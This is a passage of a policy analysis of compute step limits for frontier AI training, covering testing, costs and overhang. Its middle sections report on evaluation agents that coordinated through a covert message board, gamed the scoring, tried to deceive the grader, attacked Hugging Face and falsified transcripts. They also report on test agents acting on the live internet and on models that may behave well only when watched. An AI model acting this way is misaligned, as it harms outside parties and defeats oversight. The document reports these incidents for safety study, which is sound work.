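| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | No compute interval; a risk report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, first framework | December 2023 | As often as needed, including at any increase above 2x |
| OpenAI, governance framework | May 2026 | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind, first framework | May 2024 | Every 6x and every three months of fine-tuning progress |

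None of these intervals capped growth. Under Anthropic's first policy, the company could have trained a model 64 times larger than its last in a single run if it tested at 4x, 16x and 64x and the tests found nothing. A step limit with r = 4 would have made it stop at 4x and complete its tests before training anything larger.

The policies did restrict further development after worrying test results. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, version 2.2 barred the company from training any model with equal or greater effective compute. If a model was just below a threshold, the safety officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase, which amounts to an optional step limit. OpenAI's first framework likewise barred further development of any model whose risk was still "critical", the highest rating, after safeguards.

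By mid-2026, the companies that introduced numerical testing intervals had removed them from their policies. Anthropic's experience suggests one reason is that a fixed schedule takes up the time of people who could be improving the tests. That is an argument against very small steps, but a weaker one against setting any number at all, because without a number outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has tested late.

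### How OpenAI tested Astra

In the summer of 2026, tests during development changed OpenAI's plans for a model called Astra.

| Date | Finding | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Internal tests and expert assessments could not rule out "critical" cyber capability | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| August 18 | Smaller training runs and tests still under way | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
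| August 28 | New safety and security requirements in place | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Further tests confirmed the critical rating | Prepared a release with limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities |

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its first conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It defines a critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out these capabilities, without waiting for proof. The burden of proof should fall on ruling them out, because confirming the rating took another three and a half weeks.

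The August 18 decision is the closest recent example of a developer limiting its own step. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would train at smaller scale before starting its largest run, to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It published no compute figures for these runs, so outsiders cannot calculate the ratio between them.

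Before release, Astra was tested on benchmarks and by security experts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led tests, Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack ran commands on the host computer.

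Testing was weakest before internal use. OpenAI had to pause work already under way with Astra, which means staff were using the model before the company knew what it could do. Anthropic's current policy leaves a similar gap, because the 30-day deadline for analyzing an internal model starts only after the company determines that the model is riskier than its predecessors. A step limit could close the gap by requiring a test before the first wide internal use.

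### How tests miss a dangerous ability

**Weak elicitation.** A tester who draws out only part of a model's ability detects a skill later than its true starting point. If poor elicitation delays detection by a factor of e, the warning margin H/D shrinks by the same factor, and the largest safe step is:

r = (H/D) / e

With a warning margin of 6 and perfect elicitation, sixfold steps are safe. If elicitation is off by a factor of 2, the largest safe step is threefold. If it is off by a factor of 5, the low end of the post-training gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023, the largest safe step is 1.2-fold, and no practical limit would help. Smaller steps can compensate for a modest shortfall in elicitation but not a large one. They can even enlarge the shortfall if testers have to hurry, as Anthropic's did on their three-month schedule.

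**Sampling error.** If a model succeeds on half of all tasks of a given kind, its score on a random sample of 100 has a standard error of 5 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05). Its scores on repeated samples would mostly fall between 40% and 60%. With only 20 tasks, as in OpenAI's new test of browser flaws, the standard error is 11 points. If the trigger is 50% and the model's true success rate is 55%, the model has a 13% chance of scoring below the trigger on 100 tasks.

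Smaller steps help when the developer compares each model's score with a fixed trigger, because the next test comes sooner. For a skill that improves as gradually as WeirdML scores (k = 1.8), a twofold step would take that model from 55% to 68%, where a second miss is very unlikely. However, smaller steps make it harder to detect a gain over the previous model. A twofold step takes such a skill from 50% to 63%, but two scores on 100 tasks must differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the developer would miss the gain about half the time. A fourfold step takes the skill to 75%, which is hard to miss. Testing on 400 tasks instead of 100 would halve the sampling error and make smaller gains easier to detect.

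Small differences add up if a developer judges each model by its similarity to the last. Suppose the success rate on a set of 100 dangerous tasks starts at 10% and rises by 8 points with each model. No single rise would be statistically significant, so the developer could truthfully report "no significant increase over the previous model" five times in a row while the rate climbed to 50%. Smaller steps make this worse, because each difference is smaller and there are more chances to dismiss it.

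Anthropic's policy in 2024 and 2025 guarded against drift by measuring changes from the last fully tested model. The 2026 version is looser, calling for an extra analysis only when a new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has publicly analyzed. A system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, counts as such an analysis, so a series of modest releases, each with its own card, could keep raising the baseline without triggering the extra analysis. In that case, the regular risk reports would be the main protection.

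For automated AI research, the same policy uses a better baseline, because one set in the past can't rise with each release. The company compares the pace of progress with the fastest it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work. If normal progress is ninefold a year in effective compute, the threshold is roughly 81-fold, or two years of progress in one.

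Developers can still change the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in July. With the July revision, the company clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while overall progress stayed constant, because the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. The reasoning is defensible, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define. But a developer that changes a threshold as its models approach it will struggle to convince anyone that the change was neutral. Under a step limit, the thresholds should at least stay fixed from the forecast until the decision.

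A test can't measure further gains once a model scores 100% on it, as Astra did on ExploitBench. If the answers have leaked into the training data, it can't measure the model's current ability either. Limiting the step ratio doesn't solve the problem of leaked answers. Smaller steps give developers more warning that scores are nearing 100%, but they also expose the same questions to more models. Developers therefore keep needing new, private tasks, which take time and expertise to make.

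**Models that recognize a test.** Anthropic foresaw in 2023 that a misaligned model might understand its situation well enough to hide its abilities in some kinds of test. Recognizing the test matters even more when it measures what a model chooses to do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being watched.

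Suppose a new model misbehaves less often than its predecessor but also says more often that it is being tested. The improvement might come from better values, greater suspicion or both, and evaluators cannot tell which from the rate of misbehavior alone.

Astra's test results raise a similar doubt. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, so the change may well be real. But Astra might also have recognized the test, because it was modeled on a famous incident.

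More realistic tests partly address the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the models studied could reliably tell apart from records of real use. The scenarios varied the reason for the research, the kind of activity, the model's autonomy and whether the model faced replacement. A stronger model might still be able to tell the difference, so researchers would have to repeat the study with each one.

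A smaller compute step helps with models recognizing tests only while they still miss some. Testers can then track how recognition grows from one model to the next, and compare a model that suspects it is being tested with a slightly weaker, less suspicious one. Once models recognize every test and give no sign of it, the size of the step makes no difference.

### When the test itself does harm

The break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 began as a run of ExploitGym, an evaluation in which AI agents must attack a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves they got in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened between July 7 and July 13.

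OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. But they all installed software through the same internal service, and some noticed traces of the others there. On July 8, one agent turned the service into a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained this way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

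The episode harmed the target and also made the test less reliable. METR believes that OpenAI's scoring program did not check whether agents had carried out the attacks, so they could have received credit just by submitting the flags they had calculated. Some agents also learned to disguise the commands they ran, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. A developer that relies on transcripts to judge a model therefore needs a second log that the model cannot alter.

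The other incident happened at UK AISI in the same month. The institute ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It described the activity as sustained and potentially harmful, declared a security incident and began a full investigation.

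Anthropic has found four incidents of its own, all in cybersecurity tests built by one partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. This false information makes Claude's behavior easier to excuse.

Tests meant to show a model's full ability also let it do more damage, because testers normally switch off safeguards against cyber misuse. These safeguards were off during Anthropic's four incidents and the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions at the institute. OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

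With smaller steps, the first model to escape from a test will be weaker and so should do less harm, but there will be more tests. If each round carried an independent 5% chance of a serious incident, the chance of at least one during a hundredfold rise would be 30% with seven twofold steps, compared with 19% with four fourfold steps. Smaller steps are still worthwhile if harm grows quickly with the model's ability, but step size matters less than the quality of the isolation. Developers should build the test environment for a model much more capable than forecast, since the test is meant to find out whether the forecast was wrong.

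Speed of response matters too. The agents at OpenAI used their message board for days, while the UK institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. In August OpenAI introduced monitoring that is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A step limit could require this kind of monitoring before a test starts, just as it requires the test before the next run starts.

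## Counting the cost to a developer

A step limit makes a developer pay for training runs it might have skipped and wait for tests, and it may lose customers to rivals that do neither. The extra runs cost little compared with what the leading developers already spend on research. Delay can cost far more, especially if competitors don't limit themselves too.

### Extra training runs

Suppose a developer wants to reach a run of size C and may grow by at most a factor of r at a time. The run before the last must use at least C/r, the one before that C/r², and so on. The whole ladder of runs adds up to:

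C + C/r + C/r² + … = C × r/(r − 1)

The intermediate runs alone therefore use at most C/(r − 1). This limit equals the final run's compute with twofold steps and a third of it with fourfold steps.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

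Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 9.89×10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for roughly $2 an hour. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization and $1.50 to $3 an hour for Chinese developers, which would put the cost of the same run between $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because it uses the chips less efficiently. If half of the operations in the $140 million run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, the cost would rise to $350 million.

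Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even including post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a commenter there points out that the largest may have used more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, and values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million. Grok 4, at an estimated 5×10²⁶ operations, would cost $700 million at the rates above. The table uses that $700 million as the price of the final run.

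| Step ratio | Total compute for the ladder | Cost of the intermediate runs | Total compute if the limit counts effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2C | $700 million | 2.96C |
| 3x | 1.5C | $350 million | 2.09C |
| 4x | 1.33C | $230 million | 1.78C |
| 10x | 1.11C | $80 million | 1.34C |

A limit on effective compute costs a developer more than the same limit on raw compute, because better methods count toward each step. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and effective compute fifteenfold, a twofold step in effective compute allows only about a 1.5-fold step in raw compute. Each intermediate run then uses about two-thirds as much raw compute as the next.

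These figures are upper limits, since developers train intermediate models anyway. OpenAI set four records on the Epoch index between December 2025 and April 2026, and a developer that releases models that often may already train most of the intermediate models it would need. It can also sell each model. A $560 million intermediate run would cost about three days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

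Intermediate runs also make the next run easier to forecast. A developer planning a run sixteen times larger than its last must extrapolate sixteenfold, but after an intermediate run four times larger than the last, it extrapolates only fourfold. If the intermediate run costs a quarter as much as the final one, it pays for itself when it cuts the chance of wasting the final run by 25 percentage points, even if the intermediate model earns nothing. If the model sells, a smaller reduction is enough.

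### Final runs as a share of research spending

Most of a developer's research compute goes to work that a step limit does not restrict. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

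Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026.

| Developer | Research compute in a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The figure for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. The shares also measure spending instead of operations. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and debugging.

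Anthropic's stock-market filing gives a rough check for 2026. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of this went to serving customers. If just over half went to research, research cost about $4.5 billion in those six months. A training run of 10²⁶ operations at $140 million would be 3% of that research spending, and five such runs would be 16%.

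So a step limit would require little extra compute. If final runs take a tenth of a developer's research compute, twofold steps would add at most 10% to the total and fourfold steps at most 3%. A developer with a fixed budget would have to take that compute from its experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, twofold steps would slow progress by 5%, since they would cut experiments from 90% of the compute budget to 80%, and (80/90)^0.45 is 0.95. Fourfold steps would slow it by less than 2%.

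By the same arithmetic, a limit on raw compute does little to restrain a developer, because the developer could still spend the other nine tenths of its research compute on finding better methods. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so even a twofold limit would not have constrained OpenAI at that release. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and concludes that this favors restricting research compute directly. A step limit on effective compute falls between limiting raw compute and limiting research compute, because it counts the gains from research but not the research itself.

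### What a delay costs

Renting 100,000 H100s that sit idle during four weeks of tests would cost about $134 million. A developer usually can't stop paying for so short a time. For example, Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing that describes Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, with 90 days' notice to cancel.

But the developer can use the chips for other work. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that a shortage of compute can hold back the company's sales, because it then has to limit usage or delay new customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent less than $3 billion on compute for customers, or more than $5 of revenue for each dollar of that compute. The next customer may pay less than the average one, and the revenue also has to cover research. Still, using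 training chips to serve customers for a month could easily bring in enough to cover their rent. Larsen and Dean illustrate a much larger shift, in which a company cuts research on capabilities from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%.

Safety research could also use some of the chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July. Giving safety researchers even another tenth of the research chips for a month would more than double their share during that time.

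Staff time is a small expense by comparison. Fifty evaluators who each cost the company $1 million a year would cost about $4 million over four weeks. Their time is scarcer than the money, as Anthropic found with its three-month testing schedule.

Delayed revenue is the largest cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than three months earlier. If a four-week wait delayed all of that growth by four weeks, quarterly revenue would be 11%, or $1.8 billion, lower. If only 25% of the growth depended on new models, the shortfall would be about $0.5 billion, still more than three times the rent on the idle chips. The developer would eventually receive most of this money if customers waited, which depends on what competitors are selling.

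### What a developer loses by going alone

Anthropic experienced some of this in the third quarter. Its revenue grew about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second, but growth then slowed to 45%. Mowshowitz links the slowdown partly to Claude models that people disliked and to OpenAI's impressive Astra, though he also mentions a possible seasonal dip. If he is right, customers respond to a weaker model within months. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, is less sure that the race matters commercially and suggests that spending billions on the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

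In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gives the usual argument against restraint by one company. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore won't commit to unilaterally following its recommendations for the industry, though Appendix A lists three situations in which the company does make a commitment.

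| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
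| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. The appendix makes no commitment if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a voluntary limit would hurt a developer most. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to. Even the first commitment is hard to trigger, because a company rarely has clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models.

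Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from the company's filing. Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. It has still put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, so it evidently thinks it can withstand a short delay. A rule that binds every leading developer removes most of the commercial loss, because customers have no faster rival to switch to, at least within the same country.

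### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, examines the objection that limiting American developers would let China take the lead. Parrack considers a policy that keeps research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute used for it, while companies continue to sell AI.

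Parrack argues that racing already causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little or no time. Slower development would also give companies time to improve their security. If they don't improve it, China could copy much of the American lead overnight.

The main argument is based on the American advantage in chips. The United States is only a few months ahead of China in research but has about nine times as much AI compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American developer could therefore give up part of its lead to improve safety and then regain it. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about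 nine times as many copies across its economy and military. If the supply of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a ninefold gap equals about 2.4 years of growth.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its compute when American companies can't, export controls on chips might fail, or the United States might accidentally lose its lead.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes the case for taking pooling seriously, arguing that concentrated compute matters more than national totals and that China has enough chips to match training runs on about 100,000 GPUs. But if the US has nine times as much AI compute as China, an American developer with more than a ninth of the US total would still have more than all of China. CSIS also expects a single frontier model to need millions of GPUs by 2030 if trends continue, which would make pooling harder.

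Anthropic's small runs make pooling look less necessary. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, well within China's reach. A lead in chips therefore doesn't prevent China from training a model of that size once it knows how. The lead helps more with the experiments that find the method and with running the finished model for many users, as Parrack's argument requires.

The objection about export controls is harder to dismiss. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the controls. If so, the compute lead that makes a slowdown tolerable could shrink while the slowdown is under way.

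The risk of accidentally losing the American lead depends on its size. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the lead at six to nine months, with a compute advantage of about seven to one. A two-month delay would use up between a fifth and a third of that lead if China kept its pace. China would probably slow down somewhat, because its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal, as AI Futures Project points out. A step limit leaves most research running, so it should set the country back less than the cap on research that Parrack defends, but it also gives less time for safety.

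### Leaders, followers and new entrants

The same ratio limit burdens each kind of developer differently. In the table, a leader wants to use four times the compute of its last tested run, a follower eight times and a new entrant a thousand times. Each takes the cheapest ladder of training runs that the rule allows.

| Developer | Intermediate runs at 2x | Added to the cost of the final run | Intermediate runs at 4x | Added to the cost of the final run |
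|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Follower | 2 | 75% | 1 | 25% |
| New entrant | 9 | 100% | 4 | 33% |

The leader pays less for its ladder but more to find out what works. Denain and Wu explain that a follower can skip many experiments by reading publications, studying rival models or training on their output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A follower should therefore use a larger share of its research compute on final runs, as MiniMax does, so a step limit would raise its research costs by a larger percentage. The evidence for this is limited, because Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. A follower's extra spending also brings less benefit, because other developers have already tested models at the scales it passes through, although its own methods may produce different abilities.

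A step limit would hurt a new entrant mainly through delay. The early runs are tiny, but if each takes a month and testing it takes another, nine intermediate runs take a year and a half and four take eight months. An established developer would not face this delay. Exempting small runs would remove most of the disadvantage at little risk, and the choice of baseline, covered in "Writing a step limit into a policy, law or treaty", could remove more.

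### One developer's bill

Suppose a developer whose last tested run used 10²⁶ operations wants to train a model with 1.6×10²⁷. At fivefold growth a year, it would have the chips to finish that run in 20.7 months. Suppose also that each 10²⁶ operations cost $140 million, the final run lasts seven and a half months, and testers need a month after each intermediate run.

Under a fourfold limit, the developer trains one intermediate model at 4×10²⁶. It has enough chips to finish that run at 10.3 months. The tests end at 11.3 months, almost two months before the final run has to start.

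Under a twofold limit, the developer needs to train models at 2, 4 and 8×10²⁶ FLOP. If those runs also took seven and a half months each, the last model would be ready after 33 months, a year late. The developer would therefore use nearly twice as many chips as usual to finish each intermediate run in four months, and could take the extra chips from experiments.

| | Twofold limit | Fourfold limit |
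|---|---|---|
| Intermediate runs | 3 | 1 |
| Compute for those runs | $2.0 billion | $560 million |
| Rent if their chips sit idle during tests | $490 million | $75 million |
| Final run finished after | 22.5 months | 20.7 months |
| Delay | 1.8 months | None |

The final run costs $2.2 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a company kept spending at that rate, the extra compute and idle chips would add 3.6% to its compute bill under the twofold limit and 0.9% under the fourfold limit. For a company with Anthropic's revenue and growth, the 1.8-month delay could also reduce a quarter's revenue by between $0.9 billion and $3.4 billion, minus whatever the intermediate models earned.

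If the limits counted effective compute, which would normally grow about a hundredfold in 20.7 months, a fourfold limit would require three intermediate models and burden the developer about as much as the twofold limit in the table. A twofold limit would require six intermediate models, and even with hurried four-month runs, the developer would finish about 17 months late. It would therefore have a strong reason to ask for tests of checkpoints within longer runs instead of separate intermediate models.

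## Comparing a step limit with other ways of slowing development

A fourfold limit on raw compute would not have delayed the developer in the last example, and a twofold limit would have delayed it by less than two months. People who want to slow AI development much more than this usually propose other rules: a freeze on larger runs, a waiting period before new models may help with research, a cap on research compute, or a requirement to show that a model is safe. All of these let some progress build up unused. If the rule ends abruptly, developers can use that progress all at once, making the kind of large jump a step limit is meant to prevent.

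### How an overhang builds up

If a government froze the size of training runs for a year, chipmakers would still sell faster chips, developers would still build data centers to serve customers, and researchers would still find better methods in small experiments. At the growth rates used earlier, raw compute would rise fivefold in that year and algorithms would become three times as efficient. When the freeze ended, a developer could train a model with fifteen times the effective compute of its last one. For a skill that improves as steeply as ARC-AGI scores, the warning margin is only about threefold, so the first new model could skip that margin completely.

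It is unclear how much of that fifteenfold jump a developer could make. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman compares two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a developer that stops for a year returns to the curve once it is allowed to train again. In the other, the developer resumes at its old rate and stays a year behind. He expects the real outcome to fall between the two. If a developer closed half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, the jump would be 3.9x (√15).

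A developer coming out of a freeze is unlikely to recover all the progress it lost. Developers learn from each large run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Stronger models also attract revenue, investment and skilled staff, and they speed up research, so a developer that stops improving its models loses some of these benefits. Getting more chips also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time, so at first the developer can use only the chips it already has.

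The loss of OpenAI's models may have fallen so quickly in 2026 because chips and methods had accumulated during a two-year stall in pretraining. If so, a company can make up much of the progress it missed within months.

Stein-Perlman points out that an overhang doesn't matter if the limit lasts and nobody can evade it. The danger is that the limit ends suddenly, for example because the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it in alarm at a foreign rival. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a growing overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce. As chips and methods improve, reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper, so more companies and countries can afford to, and whoever breaks the limit gains a bigger jump.

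### Whether an early delay is worth it

Larsen and colleagues accept that almost any rule for slowing AI leaves an overhang, but argue that it does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. Some limits may also stay in place, or governments may lift them gradually.

Suppose developers recover half the ground they lose in a 12-month freeze, so they reach each new level of capability six months later than they otherwise would have. Safety researchers get 12 extra months with the models that existed when the freeze began, but six fewer months with the stronger models that come next. The freeze is worthwhile if a month of work on the older models is worth more than half a month on the stronger ones. If developers recover all the lost ground, a month on the older models has to be worth more than a full month on the stronger ones.

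That condition is hard to meet if the freeze comes too early. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable near dangerous capabilities, when researchers have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of the problem. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls this period a critical window. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens may not lengthen it, and may even shorten it if the catch-up happens during the window. The essay favors a slowdown that begins before the window and lasts throughout it, although it concedes that nobody will know exactly where the window is.

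### Why steps leave less overhang than a freeze

If effective compute would grow G-fold a year without a rule, and the rule allows a-fold growth, the overhang after t years is:

(G / a)^t

The table uses fifteenfold growth for G and assumes that the rule doesn't slow the arrival of chips or better methods.

| Rule on effective compute | Growth allowed per year | Overhang after one year | Overhang after two years |
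|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | None | 15x | 225x |
| Threefold steps, at least a year apart | 3x | 5x | 25x |
| Threefold steps, at least six months apart | 9x | 1.7x | 2.8x |
| Fourfold steps, at least six months apart | 16x | None | None |

A step limit leaves less overhang than a freeze because developers use some of the new chips and methods at each step. But every rule in the table leaves some overhang, except the one that doesn't slow the frontier. Developers under a step limit also keep gaining experience with larger runs, so they could probably exploit a given overhang more fully than developers coming out of a freeze.

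A step limit can also govern how development resumes after a freeze. After a one-year freeze, a developer limited to threefold steps would have to train and test two intermediate models before using its full fifteenfold overhang. After a two-year freeze, there would be four intermediate models. Stein-Perlman similarly recommends that anyone who sets a ceiling on compute should plan what follows it, and ideally let the ceiling rise gradually.

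### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. But he wants developers to slow down through the most dangerous stretch, and his legislative proposals include a waiting period. For perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

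The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which then build even better ones. During the wait, researchers keep using the best model they already have. At the current pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, a 60-day wait keeps them about 2.3 points behind the newest model, and a nine-month wait about 10.5. The gap would widen if progress sped up, so the rule would have the most effect when self-improvement was fastest.

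*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects with a model of AI progress that the AI Futures Project maintains. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
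|---|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Anthropic is trying the 14-day wait. According to Parekh, it applies to each model that advances the frontier, and safety and security staff may use the model during the wait. Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would delay development by at most 84 days, and by less in practice because some research would continue during each one.

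Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's waiting period would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. The AI Futures Project has proposed nine months. Even a short wait gives testers up to three months with a model before it influences the next one, a benefit these estimates don't measure. Outside testers have usually had only days or weeks.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of a checkpoint with an auditor and use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a waiting period ends. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. It would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one that completed a wait, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule through a series of small upgrades.

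annawang would let the developer keep training the checkpoint during the wait, reasoning that blocking further training would create an algorithmic overhang and give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. A step limit does block further training, so it needs a fixed testing schedule to keep developers from gaining time by submitting less. It also creates some overhang, but it prevents a model from growing past the range that testers have examined.

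### Delaying a single pretraining run

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to strengthen its security and alignment work. Parekh reports that no incident prompted the decision and that the company may extend the delay. According to Parekh, Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

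Lifland's modeling suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues while the run waits, and the company can apply what it learns when the run starts. The estimate covers only the delay, but Anthropic is also moving more than a hundred technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, which should slow its research further.

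In Lifland's estimate, each day of delay to a run postpones dangerous capabilities by only about an hour and a half (2.5 days out of 42). By the same reasoning, the 1.8-month delay under the twofold limit in the last section would postpone them by three or four days. A step limit would delay many runs instead of one, so the total would be larger, but a limit that does not restrict research is unlikely to postpone dangerous capabilities by months, so the case for it has to rest on what testers learn between steps.

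### Capping research compute

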